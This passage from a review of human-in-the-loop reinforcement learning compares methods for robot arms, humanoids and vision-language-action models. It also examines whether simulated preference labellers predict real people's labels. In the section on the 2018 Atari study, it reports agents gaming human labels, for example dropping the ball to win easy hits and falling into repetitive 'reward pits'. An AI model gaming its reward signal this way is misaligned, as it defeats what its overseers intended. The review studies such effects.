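Neither SiLRI nor OHP-RL specifically identifies the mistakes that came before a takeover. If the drawer arm takes ten actions a second and drifts for two seconds before its owner reacts, the episode contains 20 bad steps, even if the owner then completes the task. In principle, HIL-SERL's update uses the action the policy would take next, not the owner's correction. But a network that has learned a high value for the correction will probably overestimate the value of the robot's own actions in the same situation, and pass that estimate back to the steps where the arm drifted.

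In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to find and correct these steps with a method called PACT. It trains a progress model on 20 demonstrations to estimate what fraction of a task is complete. PACT marks the start of a bad stretch when this estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The stretch ends when the estimate rises for three steps in a row, or at the takeover.

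PACT then compares the estimated values of the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, say 0.7 against 0.5, PACT subtracts up to that 0.2 difference from the training targets in the bad stretch. The last step gets the full reduction, the middle step gets 22% of it and the first step gets 5%, because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the problem. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

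| Task | Success, HIL-SERL → PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL → PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% → 95% | 43.6% → 19.1% |
| Inserting a block | 73% → 90% | 45.3% → 32.5% |
| Picking up a toy banana | 67% → 95% | 35.8% → 26.1% |
| Moving a toy aubergine to a plate | 55% → 70% | 54.9% → 36.6% |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% |

Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. In the block task, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the value correction, and to 80% without the direct pull on the policy.

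The evidence that PACT makes the values more accurate is weaker. In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL overestimated the return by 0.02 to 0.11, and PACT underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's average error was larger on four of the five tasks. PACT's low estimates may still be reasonable, because the measured return includes the person's rescue and the robot would probably have earned less alone. PACT also assumes that the person's action is the better one, which was often untrue in *Q-OIL*'s experiment. The progress model can fail, for instance, if a task requires the robot to back away before it can continue.

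### Adding a minimum value and a fence

Values can also be too low. When a long task gives a reward only at the end, the value function takes a long time to learn that the early steps are worthwhile. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training a separate value function and a reference policy, mainly on successful human experience. In situations from that experience, the main value function is penalized for rating the reference policy's action below the separate function's estimate, but not for rating it above. Training also lowers the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover, relative to the reference action. States that the operator marks as unrecoverable get the value of certain failure.

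ReF-HIL also limits which actions the policy can explore. A network scores how close an action is to what people did in similar situations, and the "fence" includes every action with at least 90% of the reference action's score. The policy follows the estimated values inside the fence, with no pressure to copy. Outside it, an action's value falls with its squared distance from the reference action, which pushes the policy back in.

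The robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Final success, over 60 trials per task, was 100% for pushing a T-shaped block and unscrewing a cap, 95% for fitting a gear and routing a cable with two branches, and 91.7% for inserting a plug. Without the minimum value and the penalties on earlier actions, success on the cable fell to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered success on the cable by 18.3 percentage points but raised it on the gear from 95% to 100%.

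Another test on the cable added a penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, that version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the normal version. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is large and fits SiLRI's finding that too much copying becomes harmful later in training.

### How often people had to step in

Studies usually measure how much human help a robot needs by the intervention rate, the number of steps under human control divided by all steps, often plotted for each episode. In HIL-SERL's experiments, the rate eventually fell to zero. In ReF-HIL's, the robot passed 90% success on plug insertion at 41 minutes, and the intervention rate reached zero some time later. On the cable task, the rate was zero after about 70 minutes. The SiLRI and OHP-RL studies show the rate only as curves. OHP-RL's rate fell faster than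 the baselines' on the bell task, but SiLRI's rate was no lower than HG-DAgger's early in training.

PACT's figures are averages over training, so they can't be compared with the final rates in other studies. Multiplying each task's intervention rate by its training time gives a rough estimate of how long a person controlled the robot, which averages about 40 minutes per task for HIL-SERL and 24 for PACT. This estimate is too high if training included pauses, and it leaves out the time the person spent watching.

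A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a robot is competent. It also depends on when the person chooses to help. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in for every small mistake slowed learning, so they wrote rules for their operators:

- Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes.
- After that, let the robot continue until time runs out, even if it goes badly wrong.
- If it goes badly wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier the next time.
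- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

An operator who follows these rules will often have a low intervention rate even when the robot is failing. The rate is therefore informative only alongside how often the robot succeeds without help. Zhao and colleagues measured this by counting an episode as successful only if nobody had intervened.

Programs may take over some of the work of correcting the robot. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do and when to return control, while a person remains available for safety. A low human intervention rate would then show only that the robot's policy and the second agent together needed little human help.

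### Why HIL-SERL's scores vary so much

HIL-SERL averaged 100% success in its own study and 5% in ReF-HIL's. The table shows each study's average success without help in the final tests described above.

| Study | Tasks | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Study's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 5 | – | 58% | 83% |
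| Mo and colleagues (OHP-RL) | 3 | 34% | 50% | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues (SiLRI) | 4 | 72% | 42% | 88% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | 5 | 42% | 5% | 96% |

Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. HIL-SERL learned to pick up a USB cable and plug it in with 100% success, but in ReF-HIL's study it never managed to pick up a plug and insert it into a power strip, which seems a fairly similar task. However, HIL-SERL scored 27% in SiLRI's study and 17% in ReF-HIL's on a task that both describe as pushing a T-shaped block into place. Similarly low scores from two laboratories make it less likely that ReF-HIL's researchers simply set up the baseline badly.

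Training time is another likely factor. HIL-SERL took 2.5 hours and 50,000 steps to learn the USB task, or about 83 minutes of movement at ten steps a second. ReF-HIL reached 90% on the plug in 41 minutes of active training, and its cable experiment ended at about 70 minutes, so training may have stopped before HIL-SERL could learn the task. But HIL-SERL learned to install a solid-state drive in 21,000 steps, or 35 minutes of movement, and it scored only 10% on PACT's hardest task after 143 minutes, so short training time can't be the whole explanation.

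The experimental set-up probably matters at least as much. In the original experiments, the robot's starting position varied by at most 8 cm, and on some tasks it didn't vary at all. SiLRI's tasks involved movements of up to 30 cm, with no limits on rotation. Zhao and colleagues argue that limiting the robot's workspace is crucial for HIL-SERL because its value function has to learn from the robot's own experience, while a method that copies people gets useful guidance immediately. This would explain why HG-DAgger performed better than HIL-SERL in both the SiLRI and ReF-HIL studies after performing clearly worse in the original one.

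ReF-HIL's comparison also changed what HIL-SERL could observe. The original policies received the gripper's position relative to its starting point, but the inputs in ReF-HIL's study were camera images, speed, forces, the gripper's opening and the direction of gravity. All four methods had the same inputs and the same 20 demonstrations, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but HIL-SERL wasn't designed for these conditions. The reported spread of 0 to 3 percentage points for HIL-SERL is between batches of test trials, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

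The operator's effect on the results is harder to account for. ReF-HIL lets the operator continue until the task is complete, and learns from those successful endings. HIL-SERL's developers advise against long takeovers that end in success, so HIL-SERL would have been at a disadvantage if the operator intervened in the same way for every method. None of the four newer studies repeats HIL-SERL's original tasks under the original conditions. Their results are therefore good evidence that HIL-SERL struggles with short training and a large workspace, but not that it would do worse than the newer methods on the precise, confined assembly tasks where it scored 100%.

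## How are large pretrained robot models improved with human feedback?

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a single task, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts with much broader training. Developers take a network that has learned from images and text on the web and train it further on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. The resulting model turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shorts" into motor commands. A few dozen demonstrations are often enough to teach it a new task roughly, but it then fails too often to be useful in a café or a factory. Recent systems usually combine human feedback with practice to make the model reliable enough, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

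### Why policy gradients suit these models badly

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language network with 4 billion weights interprets the scene and writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". An "action expert" with another 860 million weights generates the movement by flow matching, which refines random numbers into actions much as a diffusion policy does. It outputs a chunk of joint positions and gripper commands, with 50 commands per second.

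REINFORCE and PPO raise or lower the probability of an action, so they need to calculate that probability. A flow-matching model can produce an action but has no simple formula for that action's probability. Researchers can approximate the probability from how accurately the model removes noise from a recorded action. Amin and colleagues tried this with PPO and found it hard to keep the updates small enough for stable training.

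Slow practice is another obstacle. PPO is on-policy, so it needs new attempts every few updates, which is practical in a simulator but slow on real robots. For one laundry task, the Physical Intelligence team collected 300 attempts per round, each lasting up to 200 seconds. That is up to 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours on each of four robots. Each update to a model with nearly 5 billion weights also takes a lot of computation.

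### RECAP: practice with a yes-or-no label

Amin and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called RECAP, which turns reinforcement learning into a kind of labelled copying:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A smaller vision-language network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs a reward of −1, success adds nothing, and failure brings a large penalty.
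3. The system calculates the advantage of each recorded action from the change in predicted value over the next 50 steps, or one second.
4. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually makes about 40% of the robot's own recent actions positive. Human corrections always get the positive label.
5. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. Training leaves the label out 30% of the time.
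6. When the robot works, the system always gives the policy the positive label.

The next round repeats these steps with all the data collected so far. Training restarts from the pretrained model each time, which the researchers found helped prevent gradual drift. Pretraining also included these labels, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the model doesn't have to learn what they mean from one task.

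### Three recorded actions

Suppose a VLA controls the drawer arm, and the value function estimates the number of steps left before and after three recorded seconds of movement. The advantage is the number of steps saved minus the 50 steps used:

A = steps left before − steps left after − 50

| Recorded second | Before | After | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches straight for the drawer | 400 | 320 | +30 | Positive |
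| The robot drifts left | 400 | 430 | −80 | Negative |
| A person steers the arm back | 430 | 390 | −10 | Positive |

With a threshold of zero, the first action is positive because it made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps. The drift is negative. The person's correction was a little slow and would also be negative, but RECAP labels it positive anyway. This makes sense if experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues point out that interrupting a robot is disruptive, and that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

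To see why the labels improve the policy, suppose 20% of recorded reaches are direct and 80% drift. If 80% of the direct reaches and 10% of the drifting ones get the positive label, direct reaches make up 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 67% of the positive examples. A policy that has learned the recordings accurately will therefore reach directly 67% of the time when given the positive label, up from 20%, without anyone having to calculate the probability of an action.

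The system can strengthen the label's effect by exaggerating the difference between the policy's behaviour with and without it. Doubling the difference (on a logarithmic scale) would raise direct reaches to 94% in this example. Large exaggerations made the real robot move too aggressively, so the researchers relied mainly on the threshold. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they labelled only about 10% of the data positive.

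### What RECAP achieved

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which depends on both speed and reliability. Each comparison's baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Up by about 50% |
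| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 s | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled |

Failures fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. Final success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers scored only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Box throughput dropped after the first round and doubled only after the second. The team ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and used the box robot for real packaging in a factory.

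The entire gain on T-shirts and shorts came from practice without human corrections. Operators found it difficult to correct the robot once it folded almost as fast as an expert. But people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, which is a form of human feedback. On the other three tasks, the researchers trained no version without corrections, so the effects of practice and corrections can't be separated.

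Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result is good evidence that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but it doesn't clearly show that practice alone was enough.

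They also trained policies on the T-shirts-and-shorts data with PPO and with advantage-weighted copying, which is similar to PAWS. Neither improved much on the starting policy, and the weighted copying produced slow movements. This comparison probably overstates RECAP's benefit, because PPO was trained on old recordings, which it isn't designed for, and both alternatives started from a model pretrained without the advantage labels.

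### Editing the model's actions

RECAP gathers hundreds of attempts before retraining the model, while *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trains the model as the robot practises. *EXPO-FT* starts with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. It first trains π0.5 to copy the demonstrations until the robot succeeds at least about 40% of the time. In the experiments, the starting policies succeeded 47% to 77% of the time.

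At each decision, the VLA proposes eight chunks of movement. A small "edit" network makes a slightly changed version of each, and the robot executes whichever of the 16 a Q-function scores highest. The size of each edit is limited, so if the VLA proposes a sideways speed of 0.50 and the limit is 0.05, the edited speed must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Only the edit network is trained to raise the Q-values. The VLA keeps training with its usual copying loss, so this method doesn't need its action probabilities either. An operator can overwrite any part of a chunk, and the corrected chunk goes into the replay buffer.

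The robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on each of the eight tasks, which included flipping a plastic egg with a spatula, pocketing a pool ball and plugging in a string of lights. The starting policies averaged 20.5 out of 30, and policies that copied people's corrections averaged 22.1. HIL-SERL averaged 5.5 on the four tasks the researchers tried it on, again with widely varying starting positions. A perfect score in 30 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% on any one task.

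Training used an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. This is close to how long the robot would need to make the recorded number of movements, so it probably leaves out the time people spent resetting the scene.

Dong and colleagues measured how much corrections contributed on the cube-picking and egg-flipping tasks. Without corrections, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice. Halving the corrections also slowed it down. Human help on these tasks therefore mainly saved time, while the final success rate came from practice. A program, rather than a person, detected success during that practice. Even a version without the pretrained VLA weights eventually reached 30 out of 30. Freezing the VLA did more harm, since that version did not reach a perfect score within the same amount of practice.

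### Following people where they agree

Freezing the VLA still has practical advantages, because only small networks need training. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep a fine-tuned π0.5 frozen and train a second network to adjust its actions. Their idea is that people's corrections are more consistent for some joints than for others. When they checked this on a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections varied about threefold across the seven joints of the corrected arm.

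BEE therefore trains a correction model on pairs of actions, the VLA's proposal and what the person did instead. For each part i of the action, the model predicts the corrected value h and the spread σ of people's corrections. The adjusted action a then has to stay close to the prediction, according to this measure:

ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

D is the number of parts in the chunk. If σ is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, moving 0.2 away from the predicted correction adds 4 to the sum for the first joint but only 0.44 for the second. The policy is trained to keep ρ below 0.3, so it must stay close to people's corrections where they agree. Where they don't, it has more freedom to follow the Q-values, with a mild pull back towards the VLA's proposal. SiLRI also relaxes its limit when people are inconsistent, but it sets one limit for the whole action.

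The researchers compared BEE with two other methods that leave the VLA frozen. DSRL searches for better random numbers to start the VLA's action generation and uses no corrections. RLT trains a small policy with corrections, but it stores each correction in place of the VLA's proposal, so the policy trains on some inputs that it never gets in use.

| Task | Frozen VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
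| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The charger and cloth figures cover only the final, precise part of each task. Every method had a total of 90 episodes on each real task and 45 in simulation.

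BEE and RLT had the same number of episodes and the same rules for when to intervene, so the 34-point gap between them comes from how they use corrections rather than from extra human help. People were in control for an average of 30.5% of training steps with BEE, compared with 49.0% with RLT. However, RLT has no public code, so Zhao, Yan and colleagues had to rebuild it. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much practice.

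The researchers didn't train BEE without corrections, so it is unknown how much it would learn from practice alone. DSRL's small average gain suggests that practice achieves little in so few episodes, but this is weak evidence about BEE because DSRL can only choose among movements the frozen model already produces. Human effort was large on the cloth task, where people controlled the robot for 65.3% of BEE's training steps.

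Simply copying the corrections lowered success on the charger task from the frozen model's 90% to 63.3%. In tests on the snack packet, BEE did much worse with a single limit for the whole action, and worse still when the policy copied raw corrections instead of using the correction model.

### Corrections to a humanoid

Humanoid robots are especially difficult to correct well. In *ROVE*, the operator wears motion-capture equipment and a virtual reality headset, and has to match the robot's current pose before taking over its body and both hands. The operator often spends the first moments after a takeover hesitating, pulling a hand back or getting used to the robot's position, all of which RECAP would label positive.

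ROVE divides each corrected attempt into three stages: the robot's own behaviour, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery that completes the task. It places the large penalty for failure at the end of the adaptation stage, so everything before that point, including the operator's fumbling, gets a low return, while the recovery keeps its high return. The estimated advantage then determines whether a correction gets the positive label, as it does for any other action.

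The value function is also optimistic by design. Suppose half the recorded attempts from a certain position finish in 100 steps and the other half take 300. An ordinary value function would learn the average, −200. ROVE's training gives outcomes better than the current estimate a weight of 0.7 and worse ones a weight of 0.3, so the estimate settles at −160. The aim is to estimate what a good recovery could achieve, with less influence from clumsy ones. The value function also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task by hand, half of them failures. These videos contain no robot actions for the policy to copy, but they show what progress and recovery look like.

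Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the corrections, ended up with a lower success rate on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated.

The placement of the penalty seems to matter, but the evidence is weak. In a version that estimated advantages over a longer period, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials with 20 trials per version.

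People controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time in the whiteboard attempts but only 4.5% in the toaster attempts, and both tasks improved by 30 points or more. A short correction at the right moment may be very informative, or most of the toaster gain may have come from the robot's own attempts. The study didn't include a version with the same practice but no corrections, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

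### Corrections without the robot

Every method described so far requires a robot and people to watch it during data collection. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot at this stage with a handheld gripper that carries a camera and tracks its own position. A person does the task with the gripper while the current policy receives the same images and predicts what it would do, but these predictions are not executed.

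When the person and the policy disagree enough, the system asks for a new demonstration from that point to the end of the subtask. It measures disagreement by sampling ten predictions and calculating

score = average distance from the predictions to the person's action − ½ × average distance between predictions

Suppose the policy makes two predictions and the person moves the gripper 5 cm. If both predictions are 1 cm, the score is 4 − 0 = 4, which suggests that the policy hasn't learned what to do in this situation. If one is 1 cm and the other is 5 cm, the score is 2 − ½ × 4 = 0. The policy already predicts the person's action as one option, so a new demonstration would probably add little.

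The new demonstrations get a positive label, and the policy then trains much as in RECAP. The system collects a second set of recordings when the model that estimates advantages fails to detect the progress a person is making, and uses them to improve that model.

Han and colleagues report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on four real tasks. On a table-clearing task, their method also beat HG-DAgger with on-robot corrections and collected data 5.63 times faster. The policy never acts during data collection, so the improvement comes entirely from human demonstrations and from choosing where to record them. The disadvantage is that the person's hand movements determine which situations come up. For example, the robot's own errors might leave a cup lying on its side, but the system can detect that the policy can't handle this only if someone happens to knock a cup over.

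### Comparing runs on named qualities

Corrections show a robot how to finish a task, but they are an awkward way to express how it should be done. People can express this by comparing two runs, but it is often hard to say which is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots serving toast. One picks it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and the other uses a spatula but drops it. The paper's method asks people to compare the two runs separately on qualities such as hygiene, speed and neatness, and people can name these qualities in their own words.

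A single reward model learns all these judgements. It takes a video of the run and the name of a quality, and produces a score. It is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to each quality separately. The policy, again based on π0.5, then learns to copy every recorded run with its scores written into the instruction, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". Zero is the average for the data, and one unit is one standard deviation. When the robot is deployed, its instruction contains high scores. These scores are similar to RECAP's positive label, but with a separate number for each quality. GRAPE gives each episode a single overall score.

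The researchers tested each method 20 times on four real tasks.

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also copying the robot's successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, with extra comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
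| Preferences on named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

These results separate the effects of feedback and practice better than most. Copying the robot's own successful runs raised the average only 6 percentage points above plain copying, while comparisons on named qualities raised it another 38 points. The third method trained the policy the same way and, on most tasks, used a similar number of labels. The advantage therefore seems to come from the more detailed questions rather than just from a larger number of them.

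The cube task exaggerates the gap because it was designed to test whether a user could choose between three bowls, and one overall preference can't express that choice. The gain is still large without that task, with averages of 73% for named qualities, 40% for copying successful runs and 39% for overall preferences.

The feedback was "freeform" only in the toast task, where people named the qualities themselves. The researchers chose the qualities in advance for the other three tasks. People used 41 different labels to compare 295 pairs of toast runs, and the researchers reduced these to five for training the policy.

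People watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it, so each label took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference. At that rate, answering five questions about a pair still takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

Keeping the qualities separate also let a policy combine them in a way the demonstrations did not. In a simulated task, a robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. Some demonstrations for the left peg were fast and some were slow, but all those for the right peg were slow. When Torne and colleagues asked for both the right peg and high speed, their policy took 253 steps on average, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences. The same policy went to the left peg just as quickly when they changed the scores in its input, with no further training.

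## How are these agents tested, and do results with simulated labels hold for real people?

A backflip has no score, so nobody can say exactly how well the Hopper robot learned to do one. Most researchers avoid this problem by using tasks that already have a written reward. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers hide the written reward from the agent.
2. Whenever the system asks for a comparison, a program adds up the hidden reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. This program is the simulated labeller.
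3. The agent trains on the program's answers.
4. The researchers measure how much of the hidden reward the agent earns, and compare it with an agent that trained on that reward directly.

A simulated labeller answers instantly and always by the same standard, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one part at a time. The main test in the B-Pref benchmark covers two methods, four tasks and six simulated labellers, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 480 training runs. If each run used 1,000 comparisons, people answering 750 an hour would need 640 hours to label them all.

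The experiment can't show whether people would have given the same answers. If the drawer arm's written reward counts only whether the drawer shuts, the program rates a slam and a gentle push equally, even though the owner clearly prefers one of them. A written reward can also include things that people can't see. The usual MuJoCo tasks deduct points for large motor forces, which aren't visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties before comparing people with the program.

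### Simulating human mistakes

Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref because real people don't answer perfectly. Each of its simulated labellers bases its answers on the written reward, and all but one have a single flaw or habit.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities (β = 1) |
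| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The myopic labeller multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.

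PEBBLE did better than an updated version of the 2017 method on most of the four tasks (two walking, two robot-arm). Both methods often did badly with the stochastic and mistake labellers. On the four-legged walker, however, the labellers that skipped questions or called ties produced better agents than the oracle. Perhaps this is because the oracle always picks a winner, so the reward model learns differences that don't matter.

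The stochastic labeller makes most of its errors when the two clips have similar total rewards. It picks the better clip 99.3% of the time if the totals differ by 5, but 52.5% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The mistake labeller is wrong equally often on easy and hard comparisons. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors do.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small vision-language model acted as the labeller and got about 46% of its answers wrong, yet the agent still learned. When the researchers spread the same proportion of errors evenly over all comparisons, the agent failed completely. The researchers attribute the difference to the model mostly confusing images that looked alike. But errors on close calls can also do a lot of damage, as they did with B-Pref's stochastic labeller.

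B-Pref tests each flaw separately, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any one flaw alone may not describe a real person well. The benchmark also leaves out camera images and tasks with rare rewards. A more basic limitation is that every simulated labeller's choices are based on the written reward, however imperfectly, so B-Pref doesn't test what happens when a person wants something else.

### People against programs in 2017 and 2018

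Christiano and colleagues compared labels from human contractors with simulated labels. On the simulated robots, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, so in the worst case 700 human labels trained the agent about as well as 350 simulated labels. On many Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

Human labels worked better than the program's labels on Ant, a four-legged robot. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The written reward had a similar bonus, but it helped less. Results on the Atari games ranged from Enduro, where training on human labels beat training on the game score, to Qbert, where it failed.

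Each task was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and others may have little to do with the contractors' judgement. Contractors labelling the same run may have used slightly different standards, and they worked at uneven rates. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with agents that had first learned from demonstrations. Agents trained with human labels did better than those trained with simulated labels only in BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about the same in most of the other games.

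The contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of their answers. To measure the effect, the researchers added errors to the simulated labels. At these rates, the errors had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes explain only part of the gap.

The rest seems to come from people rewarding what they thought would help. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating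 the same useless behaviour.

The timing also differed. The program labelled new clips after every round of training, while people labelled them about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds. Some of the gap may therefore come from the delay in getting human labels rather than errors in them. As in 2017, each result with human labels came from only one run.

### A crowd of 2,033 people

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison so far of simulated and human labels. The researchers, at Apple, trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers. The researchers trained ten agents for each condition, each on 1,000 labels from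 either the crowd or a simulated oracle.

The table shows how much of the written reward the agents earned, where 1 is the amount earned by an agent trained directly on that reward. The first column comes from a separate test in which agents trained briefly on one round of labels.

| Task | One round only (crowd / oracle) | Until the last round (crowd / oracle) | After the last round (crowd / oracle) |
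|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were better at the start, when the robot was moving almost at random. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd sometimes calling ties, which the oracle never did. This fits B-Pref's results with the four-legged walker. Agents trained on the two sets of labels then did about equally well until the last round, after which those trained on the crowd's labels fell behind, especially at standing.

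The researchers attribute this to people finding it hard to choose between clips once the behaviour is close to the target. But people also agreed with each other more as training went on, with agreement rising from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the eighth round, agreement was strong for most of the standing clips, yet standing was also the task on which the crowd matched the oracle least. This suggests that people shared an idea of good standing that differed from the written reward, rather than guessing.

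Choosing labels that people agreed on didn't help much either. Agents trained on the 100 first-round comparisons with the strongest agreement scored 0.55 at standing and 0.56 at walking, while agents trained on a random 100 scored 0.66 and 0.87. Only running improved, and only slightly, from 1.01 with the random comparisons to 1.08 with the strongest-agreement ones.

The study used the majority label from 50 people, which is much less erratic than the label of one owner at home, so the gap for a single labeller could be larger. The ten runs used different random halves of the same labelled clips, so they don't show how much results would vary between groups of labellers. Simulated labellers are mainly used to compare learning methods, but the study tested only one, so it can't show whether a method that does better with simulated labels also does better with people.

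### Later tests with people

Some evidence suggests that such rankings can hold for real people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have labellers rate single clips on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Unlike a comparison, ratings can show that two clips are both bad. With simulated ratings, their method matched or outperformed an older rating-based method. It also did better with ratings from real participants on two robot tasks, although the participants differed a lot from each other.

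The average loss from switching to human labels can also be small. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on recordings averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, over five runs. The four people who labelled the robot-arm tasks had no background in robotics. Scores for opening a door and opening a drawer hardly changed, but the score for one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. In the results table, two tasks have identical means and spreads with simulated labels, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tasks, the averages are 87.1 and 83.1.

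A much larger mismatch appears in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which checked existing human labels for two sets of recordings of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. People's answers contradicted the written reward in 60% of comparisons for one set and 55% for the other. The paper attributes its method's limited success on the task to noise in these answers. However, random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time. People may have judged something that the reward doesn't measure, such as how secure the grip looked. If so, the method was learning what they wanted but scored lower because it was evaluated on the written reward.

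People's answers also depend on what they believe about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed this in a human experiment and found that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Suppose a clip ends with the drawer arm's fingertip resting on the edge of an open drawer. An owner who thinks the arm is skilled will expect it to push next, while one who has seen it fail will expect it to slip. Simulated labels computed by adding up rewards don't account for these expectations.

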